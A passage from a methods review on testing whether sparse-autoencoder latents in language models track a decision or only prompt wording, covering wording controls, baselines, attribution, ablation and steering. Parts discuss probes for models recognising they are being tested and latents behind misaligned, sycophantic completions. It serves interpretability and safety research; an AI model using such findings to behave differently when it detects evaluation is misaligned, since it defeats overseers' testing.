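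Using probabilities also helps when a model always prefers the same action. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Llama-3-8B's likelier action was "Defect" on all 100 of their test prompts, so the prompts could not be split into two groups by preferred action. The average probability of "Defect" was only 0.607, so the probability could have varied between prompts even though the preferred action did not.

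An earlier version of the study reported that a probe could read the game-theoretically correct action from the model. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos traced that result to pooling data from two versions of their code. An analysis can stratify by software version, or by anything else that differs between batches of trials, in the same way it stratifies by wording.

The logit difference favours latents tied to the next word, so if the model writes a sentence before calling the tool, the share of repeated runs that end in a call is a better measure.

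### Minimal pairs of equal length

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in one small way. It works best with a third prompt that has a similar edit that doesn't affect the choice. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used such triples to test SAE latents on the choice between "is" and "are". They made 32,000 prompts by filling ten templates with 40 subjects and 20 distractor nouns, each singular or plural. For a sentence such as "The key near the cabinets", a donor prompt would change the subject to "keys", which requires a different verb. A control prompt would change the distractor to "cabinet" and leave the correct verb the same.

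The comparison included only prompts with the same number of tokens and with corresponding words at the same positions. A latent that tracks length or position therefore cannot separate the prompts, and an average over the tokens divides by the same number for each prompt.

Copying latents' activations from the donor prompt succeeded if it made the model prefer the other verb. Copying them from the control prompt was supposed to leave the preferred verb unchanged, and it did on at least 98% of prompts for every model and set of latents. However, five latents from the usual importance ranking in GPT-2 passed the control every time but also never changed the verb when copied from the donor. Passing the control therefore counts in a latent's favor only if copying its activation from the donor changes the verb.

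For the calculator, the original prompt could describe both the calculator and the printer as working. The donor would change "working" to "broken" for the calculator, and the control would make the same change for the printer. Both edits introduce the same word, so a latent for "broken" would respond to the donor and the control alike. The prompts also have equal length if "working" and "broken" are one token each.

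Such triples rule out length, position, the template and single words as explanations, but a latent could still be tracking whether the calculator is broken, because that changes together with the choice.

### Crossing wording with choice

In a crossed design, every wording occurs with every action. A researcher can assign wordings but not the model's choices, so filling the four wording-action cells requires running many prompts and keeping an equal number of trials from each cell. In the calculator example, the smallest cells have 20 trials. With 20 trials in every cell, latent W is active on half of the calls and half of the direct answers, and its pooled AUROC falls to 0.5.

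Selecting trials in this way creates a new correlation between the difficulty of the sum and the model's choice. Since "compute" encourages calls, the "compute" requests that the model answers directly will tend to contain especially easy sums, and the "how much" requests that lead to calls especially hard ones. A latent that tracks difficulty can therefore score very well on a crossed set.

Devbunova varied a prompt's purpose (testing a model or helping a user) independently of its format (benchmark layout or casual text). Ready-made prompts exist for only some combinations. For tests in a casual format, Devbunova used opening turns from MuTual, a dialogue dataset. For user requests in a benchmark format, she had a language model rewrite queries from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

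*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the result as a genuine signal for purpose that appears once training breaks the link with format. This may overstate the result, because the tests and the user requests still came from different datasets, and crossing removes correlations only with the properties that the researcher thought to cross.

Testing many wordings is better than testing two. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six introductions that tell a model it is being tested and six that describe ordinary use. He gave ten open models the same tasks after each introduction, then computed a direction for each of the 36 pairs of testing and ordinary-use introductions by subtracting average activations.

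Two directions computed from the same pair of introductions, on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37. Using the last prompt token instead of averaging over all prompt tokens gave 0.98 and 0.35. A single task was enough to recover a pair's direction almost exactly. Adding tasks would therefore have made the estimate more precise, but the direction would still have depended mostly on the wording.

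The choice of introductions also affected the conclusions. Previous studies had disagreed about whether larger models more clearly represent being tested. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on which pair of introductions Noël used.

He then estimated how reliably the score ranks models, on a scale where 1 means that all the variation comes from the models. With one pair of introductions, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited introductions would raise it to 0.541. If the models differ as much as published scores suggest, about nine pairs of introductions would be enough to reach 0.8, a common standard.

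These figures are for ranking models, so they don't show how many wordings a search for latents needs. The introductions also differed in meaning. One describes a private chat with an ordinary person and another describes an agent partway through a job, so some of the disagreement between directions reflects that difference rather than the wording. Still, with a limited budget, adding wordings is probably more useful than adding trials with the same wording.

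### Different facts that lead to the same choice

A model can call a calculator because the sum is hard, because the user asked for it, or because the prompt includes a warning that its arithmetic is unreliable. A latent that tracks one of these reasons would predict the calls made for that reason. A decision latent should be active before calls made for any of the three.

If one reason for a call is much more common than the others, the pooled score hides differences between the scores for each reason. Suppose 90% of the calls come from hard sums and 10% from a user's instruction. A latent is active on 95% of the hard-sum calls, 10% of the instructed calls and 5% of the direct answers. Its AUROC is 0.91 for all calls and 0.95 for the hard-sum calls, but only about 0.53 for the instructed calls. Reporting the lowest of the per-reason scores reveals the weak result on instructed calls.

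Prompts where the same fact leads to different choices are also useful. For example, one instruction might tell the model to use the calculator whenever it can, and another to use it only when the user asks. If the hard sum is the same under both instructions, a latent that tracks difficulty should stay the same, while one that tracks the decision should change.

Unlike the stratified score, this control accounts for the situation. But the different reasons for a call may all lead to the same judgement, such as "a calculator would help here", and a latent for that judgement would be active before every kind of call. Distinguishing the judgement from the choice requires prompts where the model makes the judgement and then does something else.

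A latent's low score on calls made for one reason is also ambiguous, because the SAE may have split the choice among several latents, with one for instructed calls and another for hard sums.

### Swapping action names and option order

When a prompt offers two named options, a latent can track the name of the chosen option, its place in the list, or the letter the model is about to write. These all coincide if the correct option is always A.

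In *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026) gave five vision-language models a picture and two captions, one that matched the picture and one with an object, attribute or relation changed. The model had to answer A or B, and they recorded its activations just before the answer. They ran every trial with the captions in both orders.

Caption order affected the models' choices. Qwen3VL-2B was right on 96.7% of trials when the correct caption was A and 86.1% when it was B. It was right in both orders on 83.8% of items and in only one order on about 15%. Gemma3-4B was more accurate when the correct caption was B (93.4%) than when it was A (84.0%).

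Zhao and colleagues kept only the items that a model answered correctly with the captions in either order. The model chooses the same caption both times on these items but writes a different letter, so a latent for the caption can be distinguished from a latent for the letter. The filter also removes the items where the model was least certain, so a latent that tracks the choice on the remaining items may still fail on close decisions.

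Their results also show how much wording can move an activation when the choice stays the same. They measured the distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the activation before the answer and a reference state for the same picture. In Qwen3VL-8B, the average distance was 0.27 when the other caption changed the meaning and about half that, 0.14, when it only reworded the correct caption.

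The rest of the movement was also sometimes due to factors other than meaning. In InternVL3-2B, the extra distance fell from 0.038 to 0.011 after a regression controlled for the model's confidence and the words the captions shared. In Qwen3VL-8B, it rose slightly. The reported distances are probably somewhat too large, because Zhao and colleagues picked the layer with the strongest signal.

The order in which a prompt lists the actions can affect internal readouts even when it doesn't determine the model's behaviour. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, on Llama-3-8B. In six games with random payoffs and actions called "Circle" and "Square", the logit-lens curves across layers had two distinct shapes. The shape depended on which label the prompt listed first, not on the type of game or the model's choice.

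Randomly assigning the actions' names and order on every trial addresses all of these problems. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) did this for 38 games, using neutral labels such as "Option J" and "Option F". In tool calling, a researcher can rename the tool and change its position in the tool list. The tool-call marker is harder to vary because training fixes the format of a call.

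Random names cannot rule out a latent for the situation, since the facts behind the choice stay the same whatever the options are called.

### Holding out whole templates

If a researcher chooses latents on one set of templates and scores them on another, a latent that responds to a phrase in the first set loses its advantage. Delisle and Tan used separate templates and separate words for each stage, from calibration to the final test. Similarly, *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) selected a group of twelve latents on 128 pairs of sentences and validated it on 128 pairs with different word forms.

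Strict separation rules out many prompts. In the same study's validation of a second, smaller SAE, only 58 of 128 pairs passed the screening, so it is wise to write about twice as many held-out prompts as the test needs.

New templates may still share words with the old ones. Nearly every request for a calculation contains digits, so a latent for digits would still score well however many templates were held out. The source of the prompts can also be a shared cue. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction for being tested from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They tested it on very different text: 100 real user requests and 100 prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models.

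That is a good result for a direction from 16 pairs, but the benchmark prompts and the user requests differ in many ways besides their purpose. Heidari and colleagues therefore took 1,000 prompts from a single source, MASK, and compared the direction's score with a language model's rating of how strongly each response showed awareness of being tested. The rank correlation was below 0.19 for every model and layer, and in four of the six models, random directions did at least as well.

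The low correlation is less damning than it looks, because the judge gave a score of zero to at least 93.9% of every model's responses. If a share $\pi$ of the responses has a non-zero score, and we treat all non-zero scores as equal, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = (2\,\mathrm{AUROC} - 1)\sqrt{3\pi(1-\pi)}$$

For Qwen3-32B, $\pi$ was about 0.053, so even a perfect direction would have a correlation of only 0.39. The best correlation found was 0.188, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74. But random directions in the same model reached 0.134, an AUROC of about 0.67, so most of the 0.74 could come from taking the best of many layers. The comparison with random directions is the more useful evidence, and it suggests that a direction can separate two sources of prompts while giving little information about the model's behaviour within one of them.

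In a TopK SAE, a small drop in rank can set a latent to zero, so a zero on a new template doesn't prove that the latent tracks wording. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives examples of latents that ranked 128th on a sentence and between 134th and 223rd on its paraphrase. An SAE that keeps 128 latents would set all of these to zero on the paraphrase, even where the activation had hardly changed. Comparing activations before the TopK step shows whether a latent stopped responding or only fell below the cutoff.

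### A bag-of-words baseline

A bag-of-words classifier uses only how often each word appears in a prompt, not the model's activations, so its score shows how well word counts alone predict the label.

Noël trained a classifier with 725 word features on a set of 400 prompts that several studies had used to score directions meant to track whether a model is being tested. It reached an AUROC of 0.993 on prompts outside its training data, while prompt length alone gave 0.595. One class consisted of multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests, so the most useful words included "choice" and "would" for the first class and "write" and "message" for the second.

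He kept repeated prompts together when splitting the data, so that the classifier could not score well by having seen the same text in training. This made almost no difference, since only 5 of the 400 prompts were repeats.

The wording-only baseline scores 0.993 on those prompts, so a latent with an AUROC of 0.95 gives almost no evidence of anything beyond wording. The latent could be tracking either the choice or the wording, because the two are too closely linked in that data to separate. Separating them requires prompts whose wording is less predictive of the choice.

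If the baseline is lower, its predictions can be used to control for many words at once. The classifier predicts the probability of a call for each prompt, and the researcher sorts the prompts into perhaps five bins by that probability. The score then compares calls with direct answers only within each bin. Each prompt's prediction must come from a classifier that was not trained on that prompt, or the predictions will partly reproduce the labels.

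A bag-of-words baseline near 0.5 is reassuring but not conclusive, because it ignores word order. It represents "the calculator works but the printer is broken" and "the printer works but the calculator is broken" identically. A sentence encoder, like the one Wu and colleagues used, is a stronger baseline.

### Permuted labels

An ordinary shuffle of the action labels removes their link to wording as well as to everything else, so latent W would easily pass a test that uses this shuffle.

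Shuffling labels only among trials with the same wording fixes this. Each shuffle leaves 80 calls among the "compute" requests and 20 among the others, so latent W's pooled AUROC is always 0.8. Its real score is also 0.8, so its p-value is 1. Latent X's shuffled scores average about 0.61 rather than 0.5, because X is active more often on "compute" requests, where calls are more common. Its real score of 0.8 is still well above that average. The same shuffles can be used to test the stratified score, which averages 0.5 across them.

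Noël used permuted labels for a different purpose, to define a meaningless direction, which he then scored against the real labels of the test prompts. Across four models and two prompt formats, this direction reached between 70% and 116% of the published score.

Such scores are possible because the two groups of test prompts are so different. If $\delta$ is the vector from one group's average activation to the other's and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the groups, a random direction has an expected squared separation of about

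$$\mathbb{E}\big[d^2\big] \approx \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where $d$ is Cohen's $d$ along that direction. This predicted an AUROC of 0.57 at a typical layer, and Noël observed 0.60. Published scores use the best layer out of 24 or more and count a reversed direction as equally good, which raises the figure further.

One control is to run the whole search with shuffled labels, then score the selected latent on held-out trials with the real labels. If latents selected this way often reach 0.7, the two groups of prompts differ so much that a score of 0.75 from the real search is only weak evidence that a latent tracks the choice.

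### When the wording changes the choice

These controls are hardest to apply when the model chooses one action because of how the prompt is worded. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves, with several versions of the prompt. The table gives the share of rounds in which the model cooperated or chose the equivalent action.

| Version of the prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
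|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". They no longer did so when the actions were renamed, even though the incentives stayed the same.

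Suppose we ran Llama-3-70B on 100 independent trials with the original names and 100 with the new ones. The model would cooperate on all of the first 100 and on 52 of the others. A latent for the word "Cooperate" would be active on 100 of the 152 cooperative trials and on none of the 48 defections, for a pooled AUROC of 0.83. Its stratified score would be 0.5, because the trials with the original names contain no defections to compare against, and the latent is inactive on all the renamed trials.

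The stratified score correctly shows that this latent doesn't track the choice among the renamed trials. But the word did affect what the model chose, so a latent that responds to the word could have helped cause the model to cooperate. A comparison that holds the wording fixed can't test this. Testing it requires steering or ablating the latent.

The models may also make the choice differently under the two sets of names. In Llama-3-8B, the logit lens showed a sharp rise towards cooperation in the late layers whenever the prompt used the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", but not when it used "Circle" and "Square". If the process depends on the words, there may be no single latent that tracks cooperation under both sets.

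However, the lens readings did not match the model's behaviour well. When the model always took its most likely action, switching from the named game to the neutral description raised cooperation from 2% to 100%, but the lens curves barely changed. The lens experiments used a different prompt format from the games, which may explain some of the mismatch.

Renaming an action arguably also changes the choice itself, not just its wording. "Cooperate" suggests a helpful act, so a model that responds to the name may be choosing to be helpful, which it can't do in the same way when the option is called "Circle". Tool names raise the same issue, because changing "calculator" to "tool_7" removes information about what the tool does. Keeping the tool's description the same reduces this loss.

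Models can cooperate without loaded names. With Affonso's neutral labels, cooperation rates across 25 models ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. He did not test loaded names, so we can't tell from his results how much they would have changed the rates. The best trials for a search over latents use neutral names under which the model takes each action fairly often.

Wordings that nearly always lead to one action can still provide evidence if there are many of them. With 30 wordings, we can compare a latent's average activation under each wording with that wording's call rate, the share of trials that led to a call. A latent for one word will have high activation under the few wordings that contain it. A decision latent should follow the call rate across all 30, even when the wordings that encourage calls use different words. It helps if some words have opposite effects in different settings, as "write"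 did with the two tools in Gong and colleagues' test.

### Checklist

1. Write at least ten wordings and several different reasons for each action before looking at any latents. Assign the names and order of the options at random.
2. Run each prompt with the model taking its most probable token. Record the action, along with the logit difference or the share of repeated runs that end in a call.
3. Count the actions under each wording. Use wordings with a reasonable number of both actions for the stratified score, and keep the others for comparing wordings by their call rates.
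4. Measure how well prompt length, a bag of words and a sentence encoder predict the action, keeping all versions of a request in the same fold. If any of them comes close to 1.0, collect better prompts before going on.
5. Set aside whole templates for the final test, with different words where possible.
6. Rank every latent by its stratified AUROC on the search templates. Find the chance level by shuffling labels within each wording.
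7. Score a short list of latents on the held-out templates. Report the pooled and stratified scores side by side, and the lowest score for any wording or reason.
8. Check whether each latent's activation follows the logit difference across paraphrases of the same request. If the SAE uses TopK, look at the activations before the cut-off.
9. Test the remaining latents on minimal pairs of equal length, with a control edit that leaves the choice unchanged, and on prompts with the options in both orders.
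10. Describe a latent that passes as a candidate decision latent, and name the wordings, reasons and action names that the tests covered.

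## Does a latent that predicts the choice help cause it?

A candidate decision latent can pass every wording control and still have no effect on what the model does. Wording controls change the prompt and check whether the latent's activation still tracks the choice. They don't edit the activation, so they can't show whether the model would have acted differently without it.

Suppose a model represents which action it will take along two directions at the last prompt token, but its later layers use only the second. A latent for the first direction could be active before every tool call and inactive before every direct answer, whatever the prompt's wording. It would predict the choice with an AUROC of 1, but removing it would not change the choice.

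A latent with a poor AUROC can also have a large effect on the choice, because AUROC measures how well the latent's activation separates calls from direct answers, not how strongly later layers respond to it. If a latent for "a tool is available" has the same activation on every trial, its AUROC is 0.5, but setting it to zero might stop every call. A latent that is active before 10% of calls and no direct answers has an AUROC of only 0.55, even if it causes every one of those calls.

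### Different models that fit the same trials

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that scores computed from activations and outputs do not, in general, determine a latent's effect. Two dimensions are enough to see why. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths along two directions, and let $F$ be the model's output, such as the logit difference between the tool-call marker and an ordinary word. On every prompt, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same value $X$, and the output is also $X$. All of these functions fit the data perfectly, whatever the number $t$:

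$$F_t(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

The term in brackets is zero on every prompt, so $t$ never affects what we observe. But if we steer by adding 1 to $x_1$ alone, the output changes by $t$, which could be 0, 1 or −3. The AUROC, the mean difference and the weights of a probe are the same for every value of $t$, so we can't determine $t$ from them.

The span of the data is the set of all directions that can be produced by combining differences between the observed activations. In general, if the average edit has any component outside that span, the trials can't determine the size or the sign of the edit's effect. A group of $n$ prompts spans at most $n - 1$ independent directions. The groups in Guo and colleagues' experiments had at most eleven prompts, and for a typical latent more than 99.9% of the steering vector's length lay outside the span.

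Adding prompts widens the span, but it doesn't help separate two directions that always vary together. The theorem also allows for functions that no trained model is likely to compute. The theorem limits what we can prove from the scores, but a high-scoring latent may still be more likely than a random one to have an effect on the choice.

### Attribution and a probe's forecast

With access to the model's weights, we can measure its sensitivity directly. The gradient $\nabla F(h)$ gives the change in output per unit of change in each direction, starting from the activation $h$. If an intervention adds $\Delta(h)$ to the activation, its attribution is

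$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h)\big]$$

Setting latent $i$ to zero changes $h$ by $\Delta(h) = -z_i d_i$. If the latent's activation $z_i$ is 5 and the output rises by 0.1 per unit along $d_i$, the attribution is −0.5. One backward pass gives the gradient for a prompt, and a dot product with that gradient then scores each latent, so we don't need a separate run for each one.

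A linear probe can also produce a forecast. It fits a straight line to the output as the latent's score varies across prompts, then multiplies the slope by the average size of the edit. Guo and colleagues call the result the probe-implied change, $\rho$, and show that it differs from the attribution by exactly three terms:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

They give a small example of each. The last column of the table adds the average change that the full edit would produce.

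| Term | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe | Attribution | Full edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$, Stein residual | −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $c$, omitted variable | $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $e$, edit–gradient covariance | 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The Stein residual comes from curvature. The line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points.

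The omitted-variable term arises when the probe's latent correlates with something the edit doesn't change. It also covers edits at tokens the probe doesn't read.

The last term is nonzero when the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity. Ablation makes a larger edit on prompts where the latent is more active, and in the example the model is also more sensitive on those prompts. The term is zero for steering because steering adds the same vector on every prompt.

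Attribution can be less accurate than the probe's forecast. In the third example, the forecast matches the effect of the full edit, but the attribution is twice as large because it is calculated as if the slope at the starting point stayed the same throughout the edit.

### Forecasts against real ablations

Guo and colleagues compared the two forecasts on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, using an SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They fitted the probes within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length in tokens, so a probe couldn't succeed by distinguishing answers or lengths.

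When the researchers set single latents to zero, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the change in 91% to 97% of cases with any effect, depending on the model. The probes were right in 17% to 35% of cases.

Guessing would get about half the signs right, so the probes' figures need explaining. The probes read only the last prompt token, but the ablations covered every token after the first. If a latent was active only on earlier tokens, the probe predicted no change, which counted as a miss. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, nearly 30% or more of the selected latents had a noticeable attribution but were never active at the last token.

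Probes that read an average over the prompt mostly avoided this blind spot. Their forecasts still had the opposite sign to the attribution for 16% to 54% of latents, and were typically 3 to 18 times too large. So the probes did forecast badly, but not as badly as the 17% to 35% figure suggests.

The gradient predicted the sign of an effect more reliably than its size. Its correlation with the real changes was above 0.9 in GPT-2 and Llama but only about 0.6 in the Gemma models. The probes may also do better at predicting whether a model calls a tool or answers directly, because those are different actions. Within each of Guo and colleagues' groups, the correct answer was always the same, so the probes had to predict small differences in the model's confidence.

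### Ranking latents by attribution

If attribution predicts effects, we can use it to rank latents. Guo and colleagues tested this on 28 combinations of model and task. They started with latents shortlisted by FDFI, an importance score based only on activations and outputs, and found which one had the largest effect per unit of steering. The table shows how often each ranking put that latent first. Choosing at random would pick it about 3.3 times.

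| Size of the push | FDFI | Probe coefficient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| The latent's maximum activation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Twice the maximum | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Five times the maximum | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The perfect result in the first row is close to guaranteed, because a gradient is by definition the response to a very small push. The second row is better evidence because the push is a realistic size. When the push reaches five times the maximum, attribution has little advantage left.

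In another test, they chose sets of up to ten latents using some prompts and ablated each set on others. In all 28 combinations, sets chosen by attribution changed the output more than sets chosen by a Mann–Whitney test, which is equivalent to ranking by AUROC. In 24 of the 28, the attribution sets also changed the output more than sets chosen by mean difference.

Part of this advantage comes from how the latents were selected. The attribution sets combine latents whose estimated effects have the same sign, while the other two rankings ignore the sign, so some of their latents may have cancelled each other out. The advantage over mean difference was also not statistically significant after correcting for the five rankings that Guo and colleagues compared with attribution.

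One of Guo and colleagues' examples shows that a latent's rank can be misleading. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first of 39 raised this to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though ablating the first changed the activations four times as much. Neither ablation changed the model's most likely answer. They picked the example after seeing their overall results, under a rule that required attribution to do better.

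### Attribution from two answers to the same prompt

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used the same idea at OpenAI to search an SAE for latents behind unwanted behaviour. They sampled a model several times on one prompt and kept pairs of completions, one with the behaviour and one without. For each completion, they estimated how much its log-loss, which is low when the model finds the completion likely, would rise if a latent's direction went back to its average strength:

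$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at prompt token $t$, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss. They averaged $\delta_{i,t}$ over the prompt's tokens for each completion, then subtracted one average from the other.

Unlike AUROC, this score can distinguish latents even when all the runs share one prompt, because each completion has its own loss and the gradients therefore differ between runs. When the first token determines whether the model makes a tool call, the difference between the two losses is the logit difference between the tool-call marker and the ordinary word.

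In their first case study, a model trained to give wrong health information had become misaligned more broadly. They ranked latents by attribution using 35 pairs of completions, steered with each of the top 100, and had GPT-5 grade the results. For comparison, they took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between this model and an aligned one. The attribution list contained more latents that could steer towards or away from misalignment, and its latents had a larger average effect. A second case study, on a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, gave the same result with 148 pairs.

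The comparison is a little uneven because the activation ranking compared two models, while the attribution ranking compared two completions from one model. It is therefore weaker evidence about a mean difference between calls and direct answers in a single model.

The same latent came first in both attribution rankings. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent tested. It is most active on heated political writing, and it makes the model's own writing aggressive and extreme. It therefore does affect both behaviours, but it seems to do so by controlling a general style. A latent that changes how often a model calls tools could likewise control something broader, such as how cautious the model is.

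Attribution can also miss latents when the output has levelled off, as on the flat part of an S-shaped curve, because the gradient there is close to zero even though a large edit would change the output. The probability of a tool call levels off in this way when the model is almost certain to make the call, which is a reason to use the logit difference instead.

### Input and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which follow patterns in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely. They apply the model's final output step directly to each latent's decoder direction and list the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. The latent's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear in this list.

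The output score comes from amplifying the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". Let $p$ be the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, $r$ its rank, and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The score is the increase in

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third, and few latents scored high on both. One layer-8 latent that responds to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, but strong steering made the model repeat "school". A layer-22 latent for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

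Removing latents with low output scores improved SAE steering on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. On Gemma-2-9B, this filter raised Arad and colleagues' scores from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The benchmark's original results were 0.191 and 0.140, so the filter accounts for only part of the improvement over those results.

The output score is poorly suited to choices between two actions because it measures how strongly a latent promotes specific words. It will favour a latent that makes the tool-call marker more likely over an earlier one that affects whether the model decides to call. Latents in the middle layers, where steering has worked best for tool calls, tended to score low on both measures, so filtering by output score could remove the best candidates.

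### Steering with every active latent

Another way to search is to steer with each latent instead of scoring activations. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, did this for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gemma-2B played the fourth round after each of the 64 possible histories of three rounds, answering "green" to cooperate or "blue" to defect. Of the SAE's 16,384 latents, 2,339 were active on at least one token of the prompt. Chojnacki steered with each of them in both directions, which took almost 300,000 simulated games.

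For each latent, he computed the average probability of defection under positive steering minus the average under negative steering. For a latent active on "sacrifice", this was 22% minus 69%, or −47 percentage points. The unsteered rate was about 55%. A few latents had effects of more than 60 points.

This search can find latents that an activation score would miss, such as one that is active only on the rules of the game. If the rules come before the history, that latent's activation is the same in all 64 trials.

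Chojnacki also checked that "green" and "blue" together kept nearly all of the probability. Pushing some latents even slightly made the model likely to write a word unrelated to the game. A drop in the probability of "blue" would then show only that the model was no longer choosing between the two colors.

Latents for the words "green" and "blue" also had large effects. Chojnacki treats them as a sanity check, but they also show that steering doesn't distinguish a latent for the decision from one for the next word. Green always meant cooperation in the prompt, so the "sacrifice" latent could be promoting the word rather than the choice. Swapping which colour means cooperation would test this. The latent's effect is also one of the largest among thousands and was measured on the same histories used in the search, so it would probably be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

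### Latents that predict wrong answers

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) combined wording controls with interventions in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*. They studied the wrong answers that Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters gave to multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. Each question appeared in three templates and several answer orders. They looked for latents that predicted errors and removed those whose activations depended heavily on the template, the answer order, the correct letter, or the topic and length of the text. They also removed latents whose decoder directions favoured one answer letter over another, which left 55 for the main test.

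They then edited one latent at a time on held-out questions, setting it to zero, setting it to its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. They measured the effect on the margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit among the wrong letters. As a control, they applied the same edits to random latents that were active on the questions.

Editing the selected latents on the question or the answer options moved the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random latents. These edits also corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random latents. Both differences were statistically significant, so the selected latents had slightly more influence than random ones. But across 41,280 edits, 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 did the reverse. At the last prompt token, the random latents moved the margin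 by 0.237, more than the 0.154 for the selected latents.

The study also tested an adapted version of HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting false answers. A classifier using 100 latents chosen by this method predicted errors with a test AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for classifiers using 100 random active latents. A good score for a group of latents is therefore weak evidence that the method chose the right latents, since a classifier can combine weak signals from almost any large group.

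The HalluSAE latents had by far the largest effect at the last token, moving the margin by 1.76 on average, but they did not correct significantly more answers. About 95% of them had failed the screening for format and wording wherever the classifier used them. A latent that tracks wording can therefore have a large effect on the output, so a high score or a large effect doesn't identify a decision latent without the wording controls. These latents were also active on many more prompts than the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the influence of wording.

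### Changing a probe's verdict

When Tatsat and Shater set latents to zero, they test their probe, not the model. Setting latent $i$ to zero lowers the input to the probe's $\sigma$ by $w_i z_i$, where $w_i$ is the probe's weight on that latent. For example, if the input was 1.2 and the latent contributed 2, the input falls to −0.8, and the probe's probability that a tool is needed drops from 77% to 31%.

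We could work out the ablation's result from the weights without running it, and the result would be the same whether or not the model used the latent. Tatsat and Shater leave interventions on the model itself to future work. These would be harder than usual with their readout, which computes latents from an average over 32 tokens, so a researcher would have to decide which tokens to edit.

The tool-call steering and feature-replacement experiments described earlier did edit the model while it ran, and they changed its actions.

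### An intervention test for a decision latent

A sound test starts with prompts that played no part in choosing the latent, its sign or the steering strength. The edit should change only that latent's contribution:

$$x' = x + (z_i^{\text{new}} - z_i)\,d_i$$

This leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Replacing the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction could change the action even if no latent were edited, so an experiment that does this should use the reconstruction with no latents edited as its baseline.

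Ablation measures what a latent contributed to real calls by setting it to zero before them, so the trials must include enough calls where the latent was active. Steering tests whether raising the latent before direct answers can produce a call. Steering can produce calls even when ablation has little effect, for example if another latent carries the same information.

Steering in both directions helps to separate a real effect from general damage. With $F(0)$ as the logit difference without steering, the results at strengths $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ split into two parts:

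$$\text{directional} = \frac{F(+\varepsilon) - F(-\varepsilon)}{2}, \qquad \text{shared} = \frac{F(+\varepsilon) + F(-\varepsilon)}{2} - F(0)$$

Suppose the logit difference is 1 without steering, −2 with positive steering and −4 with negative steering. The directional part is 1 and the shared part is −4, so most of the change comes from disturbing the model in either direction. A researcher who tried only negative steering would have seen a fall of 5 and might have attributed all of it to the latent.

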